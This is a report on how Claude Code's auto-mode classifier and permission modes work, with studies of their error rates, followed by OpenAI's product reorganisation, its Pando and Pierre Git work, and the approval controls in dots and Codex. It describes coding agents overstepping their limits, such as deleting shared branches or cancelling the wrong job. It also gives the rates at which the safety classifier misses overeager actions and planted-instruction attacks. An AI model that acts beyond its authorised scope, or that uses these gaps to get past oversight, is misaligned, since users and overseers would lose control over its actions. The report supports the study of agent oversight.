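Wu wrote in her farewell post that when Claude Code launched, most people approved every permission prompt by hand, and that the default today is to trust Claude's judgment. These prompts can appear before Claude Code edits a file or runs a command.

She describes the present accurately for most people who open Claude Code in a terminal, but "Claude's judgment" could mislead. A separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides whether to approve the actions of the model doing the work. By default, the classifier is also a Claude model.

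Her description of the launch is harder to check because Anthropic has published no usage figures from early 2025, but it fits the original settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that by default "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (bash is a language for terminal commands). Many users had stopped approving actions by hand before that default changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts and checks.

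### Who starts in auto mode

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which the classifier rather than the user reviews actions, as a research preview for the Team plan. It opened the mode to all users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon kept the old default for longer so that their administrators could review the change.

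According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan for anyone who opens a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose latest edition covers the product as of 12 November, describes the same default.

There are exceptions. Claude Code starts in Manual mode when a script runs it unattended, and an action that needs approval then fails unless the script's author has provided for it. It also starts in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. An administrator can switch auto mode off for a whole company, and some older models do not support it. Anyone who had already chosen a different default keeps it, although on most plans Claude Code asks once whether they want to switch.

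### From reading a file to running a command

Suppose a programmer has chosen Manual mode and asks Claude Code to replace an outdated library in a web shop's code. Claude searches the project and opens a dozen files without asking, because reading changes nothing. Before editing the first file, it shows her the change and waits for an answer. It also asks before installing the new library and before running the tests.

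She can answer each prompt or write rules. For matching actions, an allow rule lets them through, an ask rule always produces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks them in every mode. Rules can be narrow, such as one that allows only the command for running the tests, or very broad. A rule that allows every Python program allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data.

She can also change the mode, usually by pressing Shift+Tab. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

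| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves |
| Auto | Almost everything, after background checks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has allowed in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

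In plan mode, Claude asks its main question at the beginning, when it presents its proposal. A user who accepts it also chooses whether Claude should continue in auto mode or ask about each edit, so one answer can cover dozens of changes.

Sandboxing instead limits what a command can reach once it runs. A sandboxed command can use only certain files and has no network access unless someone grants it. If those limits hold, there is less reason to ask about each command. Users can tell Claude Code to run sandboxed commands without prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%.

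The drawback is that a sandbox needs upkeep. Installing the web shop's new library requires internet access, so someone has to allow it in the sandbox's settings, and each new tool may need another exception. A sandbox with the wrong settings gives little protection, and the user may not find out until something goes wrong.

### How the classifier judges an action

In auto mode, much of the web shop job goes ahead without review. Claude Code first applies the programmer's own rules, except for allow rules so broad that they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. It then allows reading and most edits inside the project folder. The programmer can inspect and reverse those edits later with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier checks the remaining actions, mainly terminal commands and anything that uses the network.

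Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans those contents and adds a warning for Claude if something looks like an attack.

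A drawback of this design is that if a user writes "cancel my job" and Claude looks up a job number, the classifier receives the number in the command but can't determine whose job it is. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same material in a second stage before deciding.

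The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In another case from the log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier should block the deletion. By default it also blocks releasing code to a live service, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data elsewhere, among dozens of other things.

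Users can change some of these decisions by typing in the conversation. To lift a block, they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history Claude may overwrite. They can also add limits, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and a limit can disappear with the message that contained it, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

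When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. So the new default reduces both approval requests and clarifying questions.

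### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer the same question many times stop reading it. The company reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of the proposed actions if 97% of them were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, and this contrast is more suggestive of carelessness about actions. But a plan is a draft, and people may reject one only because they prefer another approach.

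An experiment that Anthropic published in August gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped just six commands that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both.

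The testers worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and knew someone was evaluating them. An engineer with access to a live customer database would probably be more careful, so 13.6% is likely too low for that kind of work. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This drop is more convincing because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

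Besides causing fatigue, prompts can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves a short command to run a script, for example, also approves everything in the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often prompts prevent damage.

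Programmers often avoid the prompts by making one answer permanent. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a terminal command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise against treating such choices as settled preferences. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and found that decisions depended on the risk, the task and where the agent was running. For example, approving a deletion in a test folder, perhaps because one is tired of being interrupted, does not mean agreeing to deletions everywhere.

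### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, examines how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. The researchers measured how long Claude worked and how often users interrupted it. Privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions, so they had Claude categorize the contents. They studied the effect of experience using interactive sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

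People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until Claude stops working.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as people stopped approving each step, even if they paid no closer attention. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The Decoder's report on the study emphasised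 that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or correct it (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Most of these interruptions look like ordinary guidance, and few look like users catching a dangerous action.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

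Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In February, Anthropic described these pauses as an important kind of oversight. That view fits poorly with an auto mode that discourages clarifying questions.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, the classifier stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

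The classifier did worse on what Anthropic calls overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. It let through about nine (17%) of the 52 real examples Anthropic had collected. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. With so few examples, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

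Anthropic has since changed the model behind the classifier and made other improvements to the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system with artificial attacks. The system missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Neither company has published a newer rate for overeager actions in ordinary use.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, got much worse results with a recent version. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and deliberately left unclear what Claude could touch. The classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions Claude proposed outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of the 52 authorised actions. When the researchers resubmitted the 24 actions, the classifier approved 10 in one run and 16 in another, so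 the exact figure depends heavily on chance.

The unclear requests account for most of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but does not say whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the classifier had no access to that rule. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by Claude Code and two other coding agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

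Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the classifier judge the same actions again. It approved 8% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67% in the comparison run, and blocked 2% of the authorised ones, down from 42%. When the agent repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%. The statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users would write.

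### The rates applied to 1,000 actions

Suppose Claude proposes 1,000 actions that need a decision, and 10 of them are harmful. The 10 is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the real share. The table uses the March rates for harmless and overeager actions and the testers' rate from the August experiment.

| Who decides | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
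|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of the classifier alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 84 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| People as attentive as the testers | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |

The first stage alone would catch one more harmful action than the full system, but it would also block 80 more harmless ones. Anthropic accepted missing more harmful actions so that long tasks could continue without constant blocks.

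With both stages, the classifier blocks about 12 actions, 8 of them correctly. This proportion depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. If only one of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the classifier would still block about four harmless ones, at the same 0.4% rate, and most of its blocks would be mistakes.

The clarity of the instructions also matters. Yang and colleagues found a 54% miss rate when instructions were unclear, and at that rate about five of the ten harmful actions would go ahead. Their rate for blocking authorised actions would not apply to this example, because they chose difficult cases and most of the 990 harmless actions here would be routine.

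A person who read all 1,000 requests carefully might stop nearly all the harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Few people could review 1,000 requests that carefully, but someone making five changes to a payment system in an afternoon realistically could.

The number of harmful actions also depends on how much work an agent does. At these rates, an agent that takes 5,000 actions would carry out eight or nine harmful ones. Anthropic says users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, so the extra work may offset some of the gain in safety per action.

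### Whether fewer questions mean more control

Anthropic argues that attention is limited and that people should save it for decisions that matter. In its autonomy study, it wrote that people can oversee effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene. The August article adds evidence from real sessions in May and June 2026. Among those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

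That comparison is weaker than it looks. Users chose their own mode, and those working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous. The sample also included only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with no permission checks at all, so the test mostly measures the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about auto mode.

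Critics object that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer over which they have little or no control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds this pattern in its review of research proposals and commercial agents. This applies less to Claude Code than to some products, because its users can write rules, state limits and return to Manual mode. They can also interrupt Claude, look through recently blocked actions and undo edits. Auto mode removes most approval prompts and keeps these other controls, but users have to know about them.

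In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Vonk had already chosen auto mode, understood what it did and accepted responsibility for the result. Claude Code shows new users of auto mode a notice with a link to the documentation, but in the terminal the notice appears only once.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better with fewer questions. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

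One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 60% of the seven unwanted ones. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, for the user to decide. That group blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, so better-chosen questions did not make people more careful. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they chose "ask" as their rule and then said yes when the assistant asked. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

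The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, and the model in the second group passed difficult cases to the user. Claude Code's classifier normally blocks the action instead of asking the user, so it can protect someone who is not paying attention. Yan's results are therefore evidence against the idea that people will examine a few questions closely, but not against automatic blocking. They are also a reason to distrust surveys in which users say they feel in control.

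On current evidence, auto mode is safer than approving prompts out of habit, and probably less safe than carefully reviewing a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. For everything else, the best-supported way to keep control is to tell Claude at the start what it may touch. Users in auto mode mostly have to remember to do this themselves, because Claude is less likely to ask.

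## OpenAI's Core Products group

Wu joined Core Products, the group in charge of combining OpenAI's chatbot and agents in a single app. That work was partway done when she joined. OpenAI set up the group in May 2026, while the executive who normally ran its products was on medical leave.

### The May reorganisation

That executive was Fidji Simo, then the second most senior person at the company. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported on 3 April that Brockman would take over the product organisation in her absence. In May his role became permanent, and he put ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface under Sottiaux.

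Wired obtained the memo in which Brockman explained the change to staff. According to The Decoder, he wrote that OpenAI was consolidating its product work "to win across both consumer and enterprise". The company also wanted a simpler set of products before a possible IPO. Another line of the memo, which AIChief's *OpenAI reshuffles leaders to conquer AI agent race* quotes, gives the aim as to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale". AIChief lists four divisions:

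| Division | Head | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Core Product and Platform (Core Products) | Thibault Sottiaux | Led engineering for Codex |
| Critical Enterprise Industries | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT |
| Consumer areas such as health, shopping and personal finance | Ashley Alexander | Ran health products |
| Core infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of applications |

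The list makes Wu's position a little clearer. Turley and Alexander are each responsible for particular industries or parts of people's lives, while Sottiaux is responsible for the products that all these customers share. For example, a hospital that wanted ChatGPT to keep a record of every action would presumably talk to Turley's team, but Sottiaux's group would probably have to build the feature.

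In May, OpenAI said that Simo had worked on the restructuring and would return. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports that in July she told staff her chronic illness had worsened and she would step down and become an adviser. That left Brockman with no one to hand the product organisation back to.

Other senior people left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a longtime chief operating officer and Simo among those who left within a month. Axios attributes the departures more to strategy than to the general competition for AI staff. Its unnamed source said Brockman was getting involved at every level of the company to build a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic among business customers. One source is weak evidence of a motive, but hiring the head of product for Claude Code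 and Cowork is consistent with that aim.

Sottiaux helped build Codex, and TMTPost jokingly calls him by a Chinese nickname that means roughly "cyber godfather". Wu is working closely with an engineer who made a coding agent, as she did with Cherny, but this time the engineer is her boss.

### One app for chat and agents

Sottiaux's group is building an app that would turn ChatGPT into a personal assistant. He described the plan to Fortune at a technology conference in Paris in June (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*). The assistant would remember what its user cares about and handle quick questions and long tasks. It might plan and book a complicated trip, or make a small custom app to help a user's child learn trigonometry.

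A chatbot can suggest an itinerary, but booking the trip also requires checking which flights still have seats, filling in forms on several websites and changing the plan if a hotel is full. An assistant needs an agent's loop to do this, and Codex already has one. Sottiaux told Fortune that Codex had become "very general" and was no longer specific to code, so OpenAI would use it as the engine of the new app. Anthropic had similarly made Cowork out of Claude Code. By June, about a fifth of Codex's users were already non-developers, according to TMTPost.

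OpenAI had tried to sell an agent to the general public before. Operator could browse websites and fill in forms for its user, but few people adopted it. Sottiaux said it was released before the models were ready. Operator often had to work in a restricted environment because it made mistakes when it had more freedom. He said that current models could use many more tools, interpret ambiguous instructions and work with more permissions because they follow their users' intentions more accurately.

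The point about tools is easy to accept, but the one about ambiguity is optimistic, because coding agents often overstepped unclear requests in tests by Yang and colleagues. Blaming the models also does not settle whether people wanted a product like Operator.

Nolan raises a different doubt, which is that large companies tend to distrust products that promise to do everything and prefer tools that fit their existing systems. Sottiaux replied that the technology for personal and office use "doesn't look that different". That may be true, but it doesn't address the needs of a buyer who wants something made for insurance or banking, for whom Turley's division is perhaps the better answer.

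OpenAI is preparing for its own IPO, and Nolan writes that the plan for the app is partly meant to convince investors that OpenAI is more than a chatbot company. In May, for the first time, more American businesses were paying Anthropic (34.4%) than OpenAI (32.3%), according to Ramp's index of corporate spending. Nolan attributes the change largely to Claude Code.

OpenAI originally planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. In July, it moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and retired Atlas. On the same day it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for general work, so people who do not program no longer had to use a product named for coding. Platformer found the merger of Codex into the desktop app confusing. By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users.

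In late October, OpenAI announced that from December, subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans would have a single usage allowance, measured in tokens, for the advanced features of both ChatGPT and Codex. TMTPost reports that some subscribers also received an email about a small test, due in the following weeks, that would combine Chat and Work.

The shared allowance makes it easier to combine the products, because users no longer have to think about which limit a task counts against. But an agent that works for an hour may use many times more tokens than a conversation, so someone who has it sort a folder of documents in the morning could unexpectedly have less left for other advanced features in the afternoon.

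By early November, OpenAI had a single desktop app and was about to have a single allowance, but it had not yet joined the chatbot to the agent for most people. Anthropic had begun joining its own chatbot and agent in September. If OpenAI copies Anthropic's design, it will also have to decide what an agent may do for someone who only meant to chat. Anthropic faced that question while Wu was in charge of Cowork's product work.

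### Git, and why agents strain it

In the week Wu announced her move, OpenAI also published two pieces of news about how it stores code. Both concern Git, the system most programmers use to track versions.

Suppose a programmer wants to change how an online shop calculates postage. She starts a branch so that her work doesn't affect the main version. She then saves her change as a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole project with a link to the previous snapshot. Git stores new copies only of the files she changed and reuses the rest. The branch itself is little more than a name that points to her latest commit.

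So far everything is on her own computer, which has its own copy of the project and its history. To share her work, she pushes it: Git uploads the new commits to a server and sends a request to move the branch's pointer there. Colleagues can then fetch (download) her commits, review them and merge them into the main version. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best-known service that runs such servers and provides pages for the review.

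The copy on the server is much like the one on her laptop. Cursor's *Git at any scale* explains that this makes hosting Git look easy, but that it becomes hard when a service has to be fast and reliable for many users. Cursor sells such a service, so it has an interest in making the problem sound difficult, but OpenAI and Anthropic both ran into it.

Agents multiply the server's work because one person can have several of them making changes at once. For example, an engineer working alone might push one change in an afternoon, which might start five automatic checks that each download the code. If she instead has eight agents on eight tasks, and each pushes three times as it corrects its mistakes, the server has to handle 24 pushes and 120 downloads, which is 24 times as much work from the same engineer.

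Pushes can also delay each other. A large service keeps copies of a project on several servers, which have to agree on where each branch points. To keep them in agreement, some systems put every change to the project in a single order, so a push to the postage branch may have to wait for a push to a branch about passwords. With a few dozen programmers nobody would notice, but with thousands of agents the queue can get long.

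OpenAI keeps its code in one very large shared project, or monorepo. 박정환's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of OpenAI's engineering post, says the system supporting the monorepo began to fall behind in late 2025. Pushes and downloads slowed, merges failed, and reliability dropped below 90% at one point.

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Wu's former employer merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Anthropic moved its code to its own system, Scion, in five months.

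### Pando

*Scaling Git at OpenAI*, a post published on 2 November by the engineers Aaron Friel, Taylor Blau and Ted Nyman, describes OpenAI's solution, Pando (OpenAI, 2026). Pando replaces the server but keeps Git's formats, so engineers and agents can keep using their existing Git commands. Anthropic's Scion, by contrast, replaces Git and does much of the work on the server, a design that assumes everyone is always connected.

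Pando orders changes within each branch, not across the whole project. Two pushes therefore compete only if they are to the same branch (Nesbitt, 2026, *This Week in Source Control*). The drawback is that someone who downloads several branches at once may get them as they stood at slightly different moments. This should rarely matter to most people and agents, who work on one branch at a time, but a program that compares many branches has to allow for it.

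When someone downloads code, Pando sends the same package of files that arrived with the push, whereas an ordinary Git server often builds a new package for each person. Half of the packages for new branches are smaller than 20 kibibytes, about the size of a short text document. Pando keeps copies on servers near the people who need them, and those servers fill over 99% of requests. A background process gradually combines small packages into larger ones so that nobody has to download thousands of them. Pando sends out nearly a petabyte, or almost a million gigabytes, a day.

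OpenAI reports that the median time for a push fell by nearly 80%. If the median push used to take ten seconds, it would now take a little over two.

This is a large improvement, but another company might gain less, since OpenAI presumably compared Pando with an old system that was already struggling. The median also doesn't show how slow the slowest pushes are, and those hold people up most. For an agent that spends twenty minutes on a task, a push that takes two seconds instead of ten saves little time. More reliable merges, which *OpenAI Pando* also mentions, may matter more, since a failed merge can mean redoing part of the work.

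One engineer designed Pando and a team of agents wrote it, using Codex. The work took ten weeks from the first design to real use, which began in April 2026. All development in OpenAI's monorepo now runs on Pando, so it is more than a demonstration, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in publicising what Codex can do. Pando is not available to customers, but OpenAI has contributed some of its improvements to Git, which anyone can use.

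### Pierre

On 4 November, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, a small firm that makes tools for storing and reviewing code. OpenAI did not disclose the price. Pierre was founded in 2023 and had raised about $24 million, according to *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Its team includes Jacob Thornton, one of the creators of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites.

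Codex already used two of Pierre's tools, Trees and Diffs. If Codex changes five files to fix a bug, the user sees the files in a list made with Trees and the deleted and added lines in a view made with Diffs. Diffs also has an editing mode, so a reviewer who spots a badly named variable can correct it without opening the file in another program.

Pierre's main business is Code Storage, a service that lets other companies' apps keep code in Git. One customer, Lovable, builds websites from a few typed sentences and needs at least one Git project for each. According to Pierre's figures from August, cited in 听雨's *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (2026), Lovable was creating more than eight million projects a week and up to 250 a second at peak times. Another customer, the assistant Poke, uses Git to store what its agents remember, at 40,000 operations a minute, according to 新智元's *OpenAI收购神秘团队！奥特曼要在Codex里再造一个GitHub*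 (2026).

OpenAI's announcement (2026) describes only Trees and Diffs as already part of Codex, although 吕 writes that Code Storage is too. OpenAI plans to build Code Storage's functions into Codex after the purchase closes, and existing customers can keep using the service in the meantime. The purchase still needed regulatory approval, and the two companies remain separate until it closes.

If the plan works, a developer could ask Codex for a change, check it and store it without leaving the app. The checking matters most for user control, because agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. A good view of what an agent did makes mistakes easier to catch, but it does not give people more time to look for them.

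### Did the hire belong to one plan?

吕 treats the hire, the purchase and Pando as parts of one effort. Pando handles a large volume of changes, Pierre adds storage and review, and Wu has experience turning a coding agent into a successful product. In this reading, OpenAI wants to control the place where developers review and release code, which is now largely GitHub's business. 吕 notes that OpenAI has not said it intends to compete with GitHub.

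There is good evidence that Pando and Pierre are connected. In its announcement of the purchase, OpenAI mentions Pando as news from earlier that week and says it had learned from its own engineering that the systems around Git need to change. The announcement does not mention Wu.

The dates make it hard to include her in the same plan:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January or February | OpenAI starts to design Pando |
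| 19 March | OpenAI announces the purchase of Astral |
| April | Pando goes into use |
| May | Brockman reorganises the product teams |
| June | OpenAI announces the purchase of Ona |
| 30 October | Wu's last working day at Anthropic |
| 2 November | OpenAI describes Pando in public |
| 4 November | OpenAI announces the purchase of Pierre; Wu announces her new job |

Counting back ten weeks from April gives the start date for Pando. An early report in The Information, Palazzolo and Holmes's *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub*, supports that date. This alternative was very probably Pando or a project that included Pando. 听雨 dates the report to March and says that GitHub's repeated failures had held up OpenAI's engineers. Wu stayed at Anthropic for another seven months after the report.

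OpenAI's purchase of Pierre also follows earlier acquisitions for Codex. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. The next acquisition was Ona, which provides cloud environments where an agent can keep working after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI said Ona's technology would let companies run agents inside their own cloud systems and decide what the agents could access. OpenAI would probably have wanted Pierre for similar reasons even if Wu had not been available.

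Other companies were doing much the same. Anthropic had built Scion. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, opened its own code-hosting service to early testers three days after that deal closed. On the day of the Pierre announcement, Meta took over the makers of Conductor, a tool for running several coding agents side by side, according to 新智元. With so many companies reacting to the same problem, two related announcements could have come in one week without a common plan.

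The best argument that OpenAI coordinated Wu's hiring with the Pierre purchase is that Sottiaux was involved in both the product group and Codex. He publicly welcomed Wu and praised the purchase, comparing Pierre to a computer's working memory. He probably knew about both moves before they became public, and he may have considered them together. But a manager expanding a group often hires people and buys companies in the same month, and may have separate reasons for each decision.

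An internal memo linking the hire to the purchase or an assignment for Wu in code storage or review would be much stronger evidence, but neither is public. The published translations of Wu's post about her new job don't mention Git. Her experience with Cowork is also more useful for combining Chat and Work than for storing code. If OpenAI hired her for a particular project, it was more likely the single app.

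## User control in OpenAI's agents

A single app for chat and agents would make Wu's promise to leave users in control harder to keep, because many of its users will never have supervised an agent. To be in control, they would need to know what the agent can access and which actions need their approval. They would also need to be able to see what it is doing, stop it, and undo the result.

User control differs a lot between OpenAI's agents. Codex usually works on one programming project at a time, while a dot works around the clock on whatever its owner has given it.

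### Dots

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements, meetings, budgeting and programming among the jobs people can give a dot. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December and switched them on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, promises users that "you're always in control". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its owner chooses to connect. More than 4,000 apps are available, according to the Japanese launch post, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026). The owner therefore decides what a dot can reach, but connecting a single email account may give it access to years of bank letters, medical appointments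 and other people's secrets.

Owners can also set what a dot may do on its own by writing preferences, which OpenAI calls Custom Rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. OpenAI's examples suggest which actions it expects owners to want to approve first. If a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, a dot looks up the shop's price-match policy unasked, but requests a refund only if the owner approves. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* similarly distinguishes finding a better internet deal from signing up with a new provider.

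Purchases require the strictest approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November that agents could pay without access to the user's card details, and that every purchase would require a security check. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The wallet then pays with a token, a code that stands in for the card number. For now, only Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet.

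It is less clear how much of a dot's work its owner can see. OpenAI's safety post has a section on following the work, but Karo (2026) complains in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners Since ChatGPT* that dots hide their reasoning, and worries that beginners will learn less as a result. Hidden reasoning also makes supervision harder, because someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether the dot checked it or guessed.

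Neither launch post has a section on stopping a dot or undoing its work. An owner can give a dot new directions at any time by messaging it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. A message works only if the model follows it, but disconnecting an app should cut off the dot's access to that app whatever the model does. How much the owner can undo depends on the app. They can move a calendar entry back, but usually can't recall an email that someone has read.

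### Codex

Codex has much more detailed public documentation. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control: a sandbox like Claude Code's and an approval policy that determines when Codex must ask the user before acting. On a programmer's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so its limits on files and network access don't depend on how the model behaves.

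The main settings are:

| Setting | What Codex can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions |
| Auto | Also edit files and run commands in the project folder |
| Auto-review | The same, plus steps beyond the sandbox that a second agent approves |
| Full access | Anything, with no sandbox and no approvals |

Codex recommends Auto mode for folders under version control and read-only mode for others. In Auto mode, a programmer who asks Codex to replace an outdated library does not have to approve each edit, but she does have to approve the download of the new library because commands have no network access by default. She can approve that action once or allow the same type of action for the rest of the session.

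When Codex works through a connected app, it always asks the user before taking an action that the app labels as destructive. If the app's developer has not labeled a deletion as destructive, this rule does not apply to it.

With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers the prompts instead of the user. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that this agent grades each request to leave the sandbox, considering what the user intended and what the action is likely to do. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

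According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer looks for destructive actions, leaks of private data, attempts to find passwords and lasting damage to security. It does not check routine actions inside the sandbox, so Codex could ruin the files in a project folder without triggering a review. Requests to control an application through the screen still go to the user.

The Codex app displays each review with its outcome, and sometimes with a risk level. Companies can also collect logs of approvals, commands and results. Logging is off by default, and the logs leave out the text of users' prompts unless someone chooses to include it. For a programmer working alone, the most useful view is probably the list of changed lines.

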